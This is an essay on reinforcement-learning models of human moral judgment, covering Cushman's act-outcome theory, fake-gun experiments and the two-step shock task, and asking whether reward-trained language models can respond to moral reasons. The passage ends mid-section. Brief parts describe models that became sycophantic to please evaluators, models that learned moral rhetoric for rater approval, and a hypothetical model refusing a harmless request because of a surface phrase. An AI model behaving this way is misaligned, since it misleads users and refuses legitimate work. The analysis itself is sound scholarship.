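# Reinforcement-learning models of human moral judgment and the parity reply for reward-trained AI

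## The objection, the parity reply and two kinds of learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning how to act from rewards and punishments. Engineers use it to train machines. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals and people learn, and some of them have used it to explain why people judge certain acts wrong. This shared mathematics bears on a dispute in the philosophy of AI. Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly by rewarding the answers they want. Some philosophers object that a system trained this way responds only to whatever was correlated with reward in training, and not to moral reasons. The parity reply is that reward and punishment also shape human moral sensitivity, so this kind of history cannot disqualify machines without also disqualifying people. Moral sensitivity here means the reliable capacity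 to detect morally relevant features and respond to them appropriately. The term "parity reply" refers to a pattern of argument rather than to any one author's thesis.

### A refusal and its possible causes

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system to write to a customer and conceal a dangerous fault in a heater, and the system declines. The customer could get burned, which is a moral reason to decline, meaning a consideration that counts morally against the act. Suppose also that human raters scored refusals highly during training, and that most of the refused requests contained phrases like "don't tell her". The phrase is then a reward correlate, a feature that went along with reward in training and may or may not be the moral reason. A system that had learned to respond to the phrase would decline to deceive only because its trainers rewarded refusals. It would write the letter if the owner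 left the phrase out, and it would refuse to help a husband who said "don't tell her" about a surprise birthday party.

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, the philosopher Jen Semler draws the usual philosophical distinction between acting from morality and acting merely in accordance with it. The distinction matters in practice because something that merely correlates with morality can stop doing so at any moment. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities make this point in a *Nature* paper that the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) describes. They write that proof of moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well at scale, for instance if a hospital relied on it to allocate organs.

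Versions of the worry predate language models. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* discusses the philosopher Susan Wolf's imagined robot, which makes choices, but only because its programming makes it choose as it does. Wolf concluded that the robot is not a free and responsible being, and that a purely rational person would not feel towards it the attitudes, such as resentment, that people feel towards responsible agents.

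*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives a recent version of the objection. Raters, or AI systems standing in for them, give high marks to answers that invoke human rights, universal principles and minimising harm. Training therefore teaches a model to use such language whenever it faces a dilemma, whether or not it has adopted the principles. That is a good reason to put little trust in a chatbot's high-minded moral language. But the incentive alone doesn't show that the model lacks the principles, since its answers would have earned high marks either way. The same paper cites An and Du (2025), who found that reinforcement learning on structured moral reasoning improved how models handled material outside their training data. So even on this account, the problem lies more in what the raters rewarded than in the use of reward itself.

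The parity reply compares reward-trained AI with children. Parents scold children who lie and praise those who admit it, and adult honesty comes partly from this treatment. If learning this way does not stop people from responding to moral reasons, it does not by itself stop an AI from doing so.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, in The Gradient, is one instance of the pattern. Human guilt works at least partly as error correction. Other people's blame leads a person to revise how they represent the situations in which they chose wrongly. The essay describes a hypothetical machine guilt that would do the same job. An argument like this requires only that reward play a real part in shaping an agent. It does not depend on the reward hypothesis, the much bolder idea that all goals and purposes come down to maximising reward, which Julia Haas and Richard Sutton debate in the Schwartz Reisman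 Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

The words "by itself" matter because something unrelated to reward might prevent an AI from responding to moral reasons. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not moral agents because their operation consists entirely of probabilistic mappings from input to output, and because their words have only derived intentionality, or aboutness, while responsibility requires the intrinsic kind. This argument does not depend on whether the system was ever trained by reward, so the parity reply does not answer it.

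### What it takes to respond to a reason

Whether the heater system responds to the danger or to the phrase depends on what it would do in other circumstances. Philosophers of free will have long studied similar questions to work out what a person needs in order to be morally responsible. They use the term "reasons-responsiveness" for the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ.

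John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They split the capacity into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to choose and act on those reasons. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) explains that the method is to hold fixed the kind of mechanism that produced the act and ask what the agent would have done had the reasons been different. "Mechanism" here means little more than the way the act came about.

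The exact conditions are stricter for receptivity than for reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain them with the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. Receptivity must be regular, which means there must be an understandable pattern of possible situations in which the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason. A buyer who would recognise that $5 million is too much for a ticket, but not that $6 million is, fails this condition because the pattern makes no sense. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza defend this weaker requirement by holding that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that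 can react to one such reason can react to any.

*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains the choice of such an uneven pair of demands. Strong responsiveness is too strict a requirement for people. A shoplifter could meet the weak requirement through some strange pattern of responses and still not seem responsible for stealing, so that requirement is too lenient.

Todd and Tognazzini think the account still holds some people responsible when it shouldn't. They imagine Tony, who recognises everybody's pain as a reason not to slap them, except for one person, whose pain he cannot see as a reason. He slaps that person to amuse a friend. Tony's mechanism responds to reasons in all other cases, so the account makes him responsible for the slap, although he could not have recognised what was wrong with it. Anyone who finds a blind spot for a single victim implausible can suppose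 instead that Tony cannot see anyone's pain as a reason but recognises every other type of reason, and the same problem arises.

The Tony case was meant to challenge a theory of responsibility, but it also illustrates what can go wrong in a trained system. Good responses in general don't show that a model is responding to the reason that matters in a particular case. A model might refuse harmful requests across thousands of tests, yet be completely insensitive to one kind of harm that its raters never encountered.

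Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, breaks responsiveness to moral reasons into components that one can check separately. An agent has to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons for or against an act, and change its decision when those features change. To distinguish noticing a feature from treating it as a reason, she gives the example of Aleks, who is choosing between two paths home. The quicker one would injure a bystander. Aleks may recognize the injury as morally salient and yet not count it against taking that path. Conversely, a person may know that pain counts against an act but be bad at reading pain in faces.

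To illustrate the ability to change a decision, Semler describes an agent who must divide money between two people. The division should change if it turns out that one of them stole from the other, or if facts emerge about how each would spend the money. Semler calls this ability regulative control, but Fischer reserves that phrase for real access to alternative possibilities.

Semler argues that an agent could have all of this without consciousness. Carissa Véliz holds that an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that humans usually get moral information through feeling, but that an agent could get the same information in other ways. She does not infer that present machines qualify, and she explicitly excludes simple chatbots. She also excludes young children, which matters for the parity reply's appeal to childhood. The people who clearly respond to moral reasons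 are adults, whom reward helped to form but who also changed in some way after early childhood.

*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a bolder claim. It applies Fischer and Ravizza's idea to AI, holds that weak responsiveness to reasons is sufficient for both humans and machines, and finds that current language models arguably show some. It argues that a model cannot manage demanding exchanges with people unless it tracks their reasons, meaning what they want, and that a system able to respond to someone else's reasons might also respond to its own. This last step is too quick. A con artist is excellent at tracking what people want, so having that skill doesn't show whether one gives any weight to their interests.

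### What the learner stores

Whether a learner can respond to reasons depends on what it keeps from its experience. Model-free and model-based reinforcement-learning models differ in what they keep.

Model-free learning stores a value for each act in each situation, built up from past reward, without representing what the act leads to. Let *Q* be the stored value of an act, *r* the reward that follows it on this occasion (a negative number for a punishment) and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each experience the learner replaces the old value with a new one:

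*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. For example, suppose a child has never hit anyone, so hitting starts with a value of 0, and the parents respond to every blow with a punishment worth −1. If α is 0.3, the first punishment moves the value to 0 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0) = −0.30. The second moves it to −0.30 + 0.3 × (−1 + 0.30) = −0.51, and the third to −0.657. The steps get smaller because the prediction error shrinks as the value approaches −1. After *n* punishments the value is −(1 − 0.7ⁿ), so ten of them bring it to about −0.97. The learner stores only the current value, with no record of the individual punishments.

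Model-based learning builds a causal model of the world and chooses acts by the outcomes the model predicts. The learner works out the value of hitting when it needs it, by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up:

*V*(hit) = Σ *P*(outcome | hit) × worth(outcome)

If the only outcome that matters to this learner is a punishment worth −1, and hitting is certain to bring it, hitting has a value of −1. Now the parents stop punishing altogether, and the child finds out.

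| What has happened | Model-free value of hitting | Model-based value of hitting |
|---|---|---|
| Three punishments | −0.657 | −1 |
| Punishment has ended; no blow since | −0.657 | 0 |
| One unpunished blow | −0.460 | 0 |
| Two unpunished blows | −0.322 | 0 |
| Three unpunished blows | −0.225 | 0 |

The model-based value changes at once. The model-free value does not change until the child hits someone and is not punished, and a child with a negative value for hitting will seldom hit anyone. A stored value can therefore persist long after the punishment that produced it has stopped.

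Once punishment ends, the learner in the right-hand column has no reason to avoid hitting, so that column should not be read as the moral one. Suppose its model also predicts that the other child will cry, and that crying has a reward of −0.8. The end of punishment then raises the value of hitting from −1.8 to −0.8, and hitting remains a bad choice. A causal model allows a learner to respond to harm, but whether it does depends on the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each event gives.

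*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes how children receive both sorts of input. They learn from experience that hitting and pushing bring punishment and signs of distress in the victim, and adults tell them that hurting people is forbidden and warn them of the consequences. Crockett proposes that both experience and instruction attach negative value to harmful physical acts. She also points to algorithms in which a causal model retrains stored values by simulation. A person could in this way change an act's stored value by thinking through its consequences, without performing it, so the second row of the table need not be permanent. If human brains do this, the part of moral learning that can represent reasons can correct the part that cannot, which makes the human case look better than the update rule alone would suggest.

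The rule above deals only with reward that comes straight after the act. To handle longer chains, algorithms treat the value of the next situation as a reward. The prediction error becomes *r* + γ*V*(next situation) − *V*(present situation), where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Value then spreads backwards in time, so a parent's frown that regularly comes before a punishment becomes punishing on its own. Something very similar happens in brains. When experimenters gave monkeys juice after a visual cue, neurons that release dopamine at first fired at the juice. Once the monkeys had learned that the cue reliably predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead. Because of findings like these, the human side of the parity reply is more than a loose comparison.

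Crockett's third system is Pavlovian. A Pavlovian response is a built-in reaction, such as withdrawal, to a stimulus or to a cue that predicts it. Learning can change which cues trigger the reaction, but not the reaction itself. One such reaction to an unpleasant prospect is freezing. Someone who freezes at the thought of a scream refrains from harm without calculating anything or relying on a stored value for the act. In the computational models Crockett draws on, the values from all three systems add up, and the total sets the probability of each act. A single refusal to hurt someone may therefore have several causes, and psychologists have built theories of moral judgment on attempts to distinguish them.

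### The rat that has eaten enough

Ordinary behaviour often doesn't show which system is controlling it, because a stored value and a predicted punishment will both keep a child from hitting. To find out, experimenters use the devaluation test, in which they make an outcome worthless and see whether the learner still performs the act that used to produce it. For example, a rat on a restricted diet learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters take it out of the apparatus, feed it until it loses interest in eating, and put it straight back.

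Under some conditions the rat resumes pressing the lever for food it does not want. Model-free learning explains this easily, because pressing has a high stored value and nothing links that value to food. Under other conditions the rat presses less, as expected if it represents the lever as a way to get food. Psychologists call the persistent behaviour habitual and the flexible behaviour goal-directed, and rats and humans are capable of both. Both can even occur within a single task. In some experiments that required a sequence of acts, animals carried out the first act and then left out the next.

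The test is harder to apply to morality. A child who still won't hit after the parents stop punishing hitting resembles the rat that keeps pressing when full. But hitting had two bad outcomes, the punishment and the other child's pain, and the parents have removed only the punishment. The child may be refraining out of habit or because hitting would still hurt the other child. Only a change in the pain itself would distinguish the two explanations.

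### How reward shapes a language model

A language model is a network with a vast number of adjustable weights that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. An algorithm first trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting the weights so that the words that actually came next become more probable. This feedback supplies the right answer, whereas reward only grades the answer given. Reward is used later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) outlines. A reward model learns from people's feedback what they favour, and its scores then guide changes to the policy, the trained disposition that maps situations to actions. In some schemes an AI system does the judging instead. Either way, the tuning alters the weights, and with them the probabilities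 of the model's possible answers. Sutton and Barto note in the chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* of their textbook that a learned policy can select actions without consulting a value function, even if a value function helped to train it. A finished language model likewise doesn't need to look up a reward when it answers.

This rules out a common version of the objection, that the heater system refuses in order to get a reward. No reward is on offer when the shop owner types the request. An adult who tells the truth when nobody is there to praise her is in a similar position, however her parents taught her to be honest. Reinforcement learning also doesn't require a learner that wants reward, because a reward need only make the preceding act more likely in future. The serious form of the objection is about whether training produced a disposition to respond to the danger or to the words "don't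 tell her".

Training on reward sometimes teaches a model the wrong thing. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes sycophancy, in which models trained to match users' beliefs begin to please their evaluators at the expense of truth. These models learned to agree because agreement tended to be rewarded.

It is less clear where a tuned language model falls between the two kinds of learner. The tuning looks model-free, since it strengthens answers that scored well without calculating their effects in the world. But the model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about what hurts people and why. A policy that draws on that material could respond to predicted harm, even though a crude rule did the tuning. The training method doesn't settle which kind of learner the model is, so one has to look at its behaviour.

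### Four questions for every case

Comparisons between children, rats and language models are easy to get wrong, partly because "reward" can mean a scolding, a food pellet or a number from a reward model. Four questions help to distinguish these cases.

1. What served as reward? A victim's tears are closely tied to the harm. A rater's mark is tied to what the rater noticed and liked, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* warns that nothing in the method guarantees that the feedback comes from someone judging morally.
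2. What kind of learning used it? A bare stored value cannot follow a change in the reasons until new experience or simulation revises it. A causal model can, if the right outcomes have worth in it.
3. What did the learner already bring? Children bring built-in reactions to the task, and a language model brings everything it absorbed from text before anyone rewarded it.
4. What does the learner do when reward and reason come apart? While the two point the same way, a response to the one looks just like a response to the other.

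Reinecke, Kunesch and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind and Yale, designed a test around such a conflict, meant to suit both humans and the reinforcement-learning agents they tried it on. The experimenter makes the agent sacrifice more and more to do the right act and measures how its behaviour changes, on the premise that morally motivated behaviour should persist as the sacrifice grows. But persistence is ambiguous in the same way as the rat's lever-pressing. An agent that assigned a large enough negative value to a harmful act would also sacrifice a lot to avoid it, whether or not anybody stood to get hurt. A better test varies the harm as well as the reward. If the reward for refraining disappears but the harm remains, an agent that responds to the harm will still refrain. If the harm disappears and the agent knows this but still refrains, something other than the harm is holding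 it back.

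## Pulling the trigger of a fake gun and the aversion to harmful acts

In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) had people perform violent acts they knew were harmless, which is close to a devaluation test for morality. If people dislike shooting someone only because of what the bullet would do, pulling the trigger of a gun that cannot fire should not trouble them.

### The fake-gun experiment

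The researchers divided 108 people aged 18 to 35 into three groups. One group performed five acts, four of them on a research assistant who played the victim. They hit his shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand at the end of his sleeve with a rock, fired a heavy metal replica handgun into his face, and drew a rubber knife across his throat. The fifth act was smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table. Another group watched an experimenter perform the same acts. A control group made similar but nonviolent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail into a block of wood or cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife, to rule out physical effort alone as the cause of any difference.

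Before each act, the experimenter told participants that it was pretend and would cause no harm. Participants then had a minute to think about what was coming, and those about to act held the hammer or gun during that minute.

The measure was total peripheral resistance, which is 80 times average blood pressure divided by the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute. It rises when blood vessels away from the heart constrict, as they tend to do under unpleasant stress. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level.

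| Group | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless movements | 29 | −28 |

The people who performed the violence reacted significantly more than either of the other groups. The difference was already present in the first minute of contemplation, before anybody had done or seen anything. The averages for that minute were 89.8 for those about to act, 30.7 for those about to watch and 29.9 for the control group.

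The effect was moderate. Before the act, performers and watchers differed by 41 points, a little over half a standard deviation, so many individuals in the two groups reacted alike. This part of the analysis also left out 33 people because of equipment failures, errors and implausible readings. The extra reaction to doing the violence showed only in the blood vessels. In questionnaires afterwards, performers and watchers both reported more negative feeling than the control group but did not differ significantly from each other.

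An outcome-based value comes from the outcome a person expects, while an action-based value attaches to the kind of act. Nobody in the experiment expected an injury, so an outcome-based value for injuries gave them no reason to be alarmed. The watchers saw the same gun pointed at the same face, yet while they waited they reacted barely more than people about to cut a cardboard loaf. This counts against the explanation that a convincing replica makes people imagine the injury anyway.

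This evidence favours a value attached to the act, but it doesn't quite rule out a reaction to imagined outcomes. Imagining that you have killed someone is worse than imagining that somebody else has, so the same mental picture might upset the person performing the act more than someone watching it. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, also allow that thinking of an act might automatically call up an implicit representation of the harm that usually follows, and that this representation might cause the bad feeling.

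Unlike the sated rat, which went on pressing the lever, most participants acted against their trained response. Only one refused to perform any of the acts. The others reacted physically to the look and feel of violence, a reward correlate, but acted on the knowledge that nobody would get hurt. A parity reply that treated people as just a set of trained aversions would leave out this control over what they do.

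### From aversion to moral verdicts

To test whether the constriction of blood vessels was related to moral judgment, Cushman and colleagues also gave the participants five dilemmas about harming one person to save many. People whose blood vessels had constricted more were less willing to do the harm (a correlation of −0.32 in 71 people). But the link was no stronger among those who had performed the simulated violence than among those who had watched it. In a companion experiment, constriction during a stressful subtraction task predicted reluctance to push someone off a sinking lifeboat about equally well (−0.31). These correlations could therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unpleasant.

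Miller and colleagues used questionnaires to measure aversion to acts and aversion to outcomes separately. Some items described violent-looking acts without a victim, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife whose blade retracts. Others described suffering that the respondent had no part in, such as seeing someone step on broken glass. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much each would upset them. They also judged how wrong it was to harm one person in order to save several. Psychologists call a judgment in favour of such a sacrifice utilitarian and one against it deontological, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The table shows how strongly each aversion correlated with condemning the sacrifice.

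| Procedure | People | Aversion to acts | Aversion to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire just before the dilemmas | 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Questionnaire two to three years after the dilemmas | 93 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Separate groups, with the key items hidden among others | 73 in each group | 0.49 | 0.15 |

When people answered everything in one sitting, the two aversions predicted their verdicts equally well. Over the gap of two to three years, only the aversion to acts still predicted them. The aversion to outcomes added almost nothing once the researchers controlled for the aversion to acts (a standardised weight of 0.01, against 0.32 for acts). The contrast was larger with separate groups, although the difference between the two relationships only just reached statistical significance.

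People do care about suffering, but in these dilemmas somebody suffers whichever option one takes, so a dislike of suffering can count against both options and cancel out. Miller and colleagues removed this conflict in an experiment about a terminally ill man who asks another man to kill him. One group rated how wrong each of 23 methods would be, and another rated how much suffering each would cause. A third group rated how upsetting it would be to act out each method in a film, with no possible harm to anyone. The ratings of suffering and upset were almost unrelated (0.13), yet they correlated about equally with wrongness (0.68 and 0.66). Together they accounted for 79% of the variation in wrongness between methods. People's judgments followed the man's suffering, which is undoubtedly a moral reason, and also how upsetting the method was to act out, which is much harder to defend as one.

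In this experiment, methods that seemed worse because they caused more suffering were not more upsetting to mime. They should have been if people hate miming a stabbing because they already think stabbing is wrong. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue instead that people condemn another person's act partly because they would hate to perform it themselves.

### Cushman's theory of acts and outcomes

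In 2013 Fiery Cushman, a co-author of all these studies, published a general theory of moral judgment that fits their results. Its main test cases are two philosophical thought experiments in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) cites research showing that most people accept flipping the switch but about 90% condemn the push, even though each action kills one person and saves five.

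The psychologist Joshua Greene had explained the difference as a contest between emotion and reason, in which pushing a man provokes a negative feeling strong enough to override the arithmetic, while flipping a switch does not. Cushman objected that both sides of this contest need both emotion and reason. Knowing that five is more than one motivates a choice only if five deaths also seem worse than one, and a feeling against pushing requires processing information to detect that the case involves a push. He proposed instead that the model-based system assigns value to outcomes and the model-free system assigns value to acts.

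In the switch case, the model-based system compares one death with five and favours flipping the switch. The model-free system assigns no negative value to flipping a switch, since doing so rarely leads to anything bad. In the footbridge case the comparison of deaths is the same, but pushing people has often led to tears and punishment, on playgrounds and in films. Pushing therefore has a negative stored value, and the two systems conflict. Stored values also depend on the situation. Swinging a hammer has a negative value when the target is a shin but a positive one when it is a nail, which is why hitting a false leg under a trouser can still provoke aversion.

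Cushman extends the idea to steps in a plan. Someone who uses the man's body to stop the trolley has to adopt the subgoal of harming a person, and adopting that subgoal has usually led to bad outcomes. Someone who flips the switch needs only the subgoal of diverting a trolley. The theory can explain why people judge harm worse when it is a means than when it is a side effect, even if the physical movements are the same.

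The theory also offers an explanation of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. Most people think it worse to give someone a fatal poison than to withhold the antidote. Poisoning is a distinct kind of act, which can acquire a negative value. Doing nothing has no distinctive features that people can learn to associate with a victim's distress, so condemning it requires a causal model that connects it to the death. Cushman cites a brain-imaging study in which activity in regions involved in cognitive control was associated with stronger condemnation of harmful omissions, but not of harmful acts. Parents do scold children for failing to help, however, so the theory also requires that people learn values more readily for acts than for omissions. Cushman finds support for this in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain where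 separate processes promote and inhibit acts.

Hardly any of the people who fired the replica gun can have shot anyone before, so their aversion cannot have come from being punished for shooting. Cushman answers that people also learn values by watching what happens to others and by being told. People can also learn from imagined outcomes. When they discover what reward a rejected option would have brought, their brains produce a prediction error for the reward they missed, and its size predicts their next choices. Ayars considers the evidence on learning by observation tentative, because some brain studies found the expected prediction errors while others did not, and the signals tend to be weaker than those from direct experience. If Cushman is right, though, much of the human training signal comes from stories and warnings, which makes the human case closer to a language model's than the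 image of a scolded child suggests.

Cushman does not trace every aversion of this kind to reward. The aversion to sex between siblings, for example, seems to depend partly on an evolved mechanism that responds to growing up together.

### A built-in reflex as the rival source

The aversion to violence might be partly built in as well. Crockett attributes some of it to the Pavlovian tendency to freeze at an unpleasant prospect. Pushing a man off a bridge brings screams and gore to mind more vividly than flipping a switch does, so it should hold people back more. Crockett notes that raising serotonin, a brain chemical linked to such reactions, makes people more opposed to the sacrifice. But according to Miller and colleagues, serotonin had this effect only in people high in empathy, so it may have worked instead by making the victim's suffering more upsetting.

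Crockett also explains the difference between means and side effects in another way. She compares the side track with a variant in which a switch opens a trapdoor and drops a man into the trolley's path. Each case has one switch, one death and five rescues, yet people judge the trapdoor worse. Her proposal is that when people think a plan through, they reflexively cut short any branch that leads to something awful, which researchers call pruning. Suppose each life is worth 1 and pruning leaves a branch with a fifth of its weight (the numbers are only for illustration). On the side track, the death and the rescue lie on separate branches, so pruning shrinks only the death:

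*V*(divert) = 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.8

With the trapdoor, the rescue happens only through the death, so pruning shrinks both:

*V*(open trapdoor) = 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8

Without pruning, both options would be worth 4.

The source of the aversion matters because the parity reply compares people's history of reward with an AI's. The comparison holds if punishment and distress taught people not to push. But if the reluctance evolved, people have a safeguard that did not come from reward, and a reward-trained AI may have nothing like it. Crockett's account is in between, since experience still teaches people which cues predict something bad.

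The fake-gun results fit two explanations. Performers may have reacted more than watchers because they had a stored value for the act, or because a reflex suppresses action and only the performers had to act. *Killing for the greater good* (McDonald, Defever and Navarrete, 2017) came closer to real behaviour by putting 222 students through the trolley cases in virtual reality. It also measured their skin conductance, a sign of arousal. Arousal was higher when saving the five required personal force, and students with higher arousal were less likely to do the harm. However, a test of whether arousal explained the difference between the cases was not significant.

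McDonald and colleagues suggest two evolutionary origins for the aversion. Brains may have evolved to respond to bodily violence long before they could follow the effects of a lever. Or the aversion may protect a person's reputation, because it is hard to deny having used bodily force. Their experiment did not test these explanations against learning. The best evidence would come from changing what follows the act, since a learned value should change in response but a fixed reflex should not.

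### Ayars's objections

Ayars doubts that trained aversion can explain condemnation, because many acts are unpleasant without seeming wrong. If an armed robber threatens to shoot the customers while Sam is drinking coffee in his favourite café, Sam's prediction error will be enormous, and he may never want to enter a café again. But he will not think that other customers do wrong by going there. The people who fired the replica gun surely didn't think that firing it was wrong either. Getting from "I hate doing this" to "nobody should do this" requires something more, which Ayars suggests is recognising that the act breaks a moral rule.

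The best reply is to give up the claim that aversion is enough to make people condemn an act. Ayars sketches a view on which people condemn an act when they recognise that it breaks a rule and also feel an aversion that gives the rule force. The mercy-killing results fit this view well, since every method involved killing a man and people judged the more upsetting methods worse. Rules alone could also explain some of the questionnaire results. Ayars points out that people who take the rule against killing very seriously might both condemn the sacrifice and dislike miming a murder. Adding rules makes Cushman's theory more plausible but less simple, because much of its appeal lay in explaining moral judgment through ordinary learning and an ability to represent harm. The parity reply would then also need to explain how people acquire the rules.

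Ayars also finds little evidence that different reward histories lead to different verdicts. Children as young as three condemn the push in the footbridge case. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, but in an online study of 8,778 people, men were only slightly more willing than women to accept the sacrifice. Culture and education made little or no difference. The theory also implies that unusual ways of harming should seem less wrong, yet people condemned pushing the man with a long pole as much as pushing him by hand.

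One reply Ayars considers is that very little punishment may be enough. In the earlier example of the child punished for hitting, ten punishments brought the stored value within 3% of its limit, so a child with ten bad experiences of pushing would end up with almost the same aversion as a child with a hundred. How often people had experienced violence would then hardly matter, although the severity of its usual consequences still would. If boys get away with shoving more often than girls do, the theory also predicts the small difference in the online study. But a theory this flexible can fit almost any pattern until somebody measures people's learning histories.

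Miller and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment on unusual harms by Dillon and Cushman. People's blood pressure rose more when they considered pulling a fake gun's trigger normally than when they considered pulling it with a string. This is evidence of an aversion to typical violence, but it doesn't show whether people also judge typical violence to be more wrong. Answering the objection requires experiments that change people's reward history and then examine their judgments, and later researchers ran some.

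Ayars's remaining objection is to Cushman's explanation of why people judge intended harm worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Cushman compares the goal of harming a person, which usually turns out badly, with the goal of diverting a trolley, which doesn't. But whoever diverts the trolley knows that it will kill a man, so the relevant comparison is between harm as a goal and harm as a foreseen side effect, and the victim dies in both cases. To explain the difference in judgment, Cushman has to assume either that model-free values attach only to goals or that intended harm usually has worse consequences for the person who does it.

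Neither assumption has much support. Miller and colleagues themselves hold that values can attach to acts defined by their foreseen consequences. In their data, the aversion to violent acts predicted verdicts on side-effect harms (0.31) nearly as well as on hands-on harms (0.38). People also punish foreseen harm. For example, a child who pulls a toy from under a pile, knowing that the rest will fall and break, will get in trouble.

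Ayars draws on a 2015 experiment by Cushman and Morris on habits of choosing goals. Participants picked numbers, two of which usually led to a blue state. Sometimes one of the two led unexpectedly to a different state with a high reward. On the next round, participants were more likely to pick the other number that usually led to blue. The reward had strengthened their tendency to aim for blue rather than to pick a particular number, so habits can attach to goals. But participants both aimed at blue and foresaw it, so the experiment does not show that habits attach only to goals.

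Crockett's pruning account offers a better reply. It explains the difference by where the harm occurs in the plan, and it needs neither assumption. Ayars accepts that the objection has less force against Crockett. But pruning is a reflex, not a record of past reward, so on this account reward learning no longer explains a central feature of human moral judgment.

### The four questions applied to violence

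Cushman and Crockett both suggest that punishment and victims' distress served as the reward signal. They draw on the psychologist R. J. R. Blair, who proposed that other people's distress is unpleasant from the start and that hitting becomes unpleasant through repeated pairing with it. None of these experiments observed participants in childhood, so this learning history is an inference from how adults react.

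The aversion to pulling the trigger of a fake gun looks like a product of model-free learning. But people also used predicted suffering when they judged the mercy killings, and predicting suffering requires a causal model.

If Blair is right, children already dislike seeing others in distress, which ties their training signal to harm before any adult steps in. For a language model, raters have to supply that connection through the scores they give.

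A learned aversion can conflict with what a person knows about an act's consequences. The fake gun had the features of violence without the harm, and people overcame their aversion and fired it. The opposite case is more worrying. Signing an order for torture, or pressing the button that releases a bomb, does terrible harm through a movement the person has not learned to associate with distress. Cushman and colleagues suggest that such acts may fail to trigger the aversion. Someone who relied on aversion alone would sign the order calmly, and would see what was wrong with it only by thinking about the victims.

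## Learning which choice shocks a stranger

The fake-gun and trolley studies measured aversions that people already had. To observe the learning itself, experimenters can give adults an unfamiliar choice in which some options lead to electric shocks for someone else, and record how their choices change. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) did this in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*.

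### The two-step task

They adapted the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 to separate model-free from model-based choice. A participant first picks one of two abstract pictures, A or B. Picture A leads to a blue zone about 70% of the time and a yellow zone 30%, and B does the opposite. In each zone, the participant picks one of two more pictures and finds out whether that choice brings a shock. The 70/30 split never changes, but the chance of a shock from each picture in the zones drifts, so the participant has to keep learning.

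Suppose she picks picture A, unexpectedly lands in the yellow zone and gets a shock. A model-free learner registers only that a shock followed A, and switches to B. A model-based learner reasons that the yellow zone now looks dangerous and that B usually leads there, so she sticks with A.

To put numbers on this, let each picture's value be the learner's estimate of the chance of avoiding a shock, so that no shock counts as 1 and a shock as 0. Before this round, A and B both have a value of 0.6. In each zone the better picture also has a value of 0.6, and the worse one 0.3. The learner has chosen the better yellow picture, and the learning rate is 0.4. The model-free learner applies the update rule directly to A:

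*Q*(A) = 0.6 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.36

B still has a value of 0.6, so B wins. The model-based learner applies the same rule to the yellow picture, which falls to 0.36 but is still the better of the two in its zone. She then works out what A and B can be expected to lead to:

*V*(A) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.528

*V*(B) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.432

For her, A wins. The two learners disagree only after a rare transition:

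| What happened in the last round | Model-free learner's next first choice | Model-based learner's next first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual zone, no shock | Same picture | Same picture |
| Usual zone, shock | Other picture | Other picture |
| Rare zone, no shock | Same picture | Other picture |
| Rare zone, shock | Other picture | Same picture |

Real people usually fall somewhere in between. Researchers describe the mixture with a weight, ω, which is 1 for a purely model-based chooser and 0 for a purely model-free one:

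value = ω × (model-based value) + (1 − ω) × (model-free value)

### Shocks for oneself and for someone else

Lockwood and colleagues recruited 41 adults and analysed the choices of 36. Each played 272 rounds in a brain scanner, half for themselves and half for a stranger. The participant and the stranger had waved to each other from either side of a door, wearing gloves to hide their identity, and knew nothing else about each other. The researchers set the shocks at a level the recipient had rated 8 for pain. During the scan, a symbol represented each shock, and participants knew that a tenth of the shocks they accumulated would be delivered at the end.

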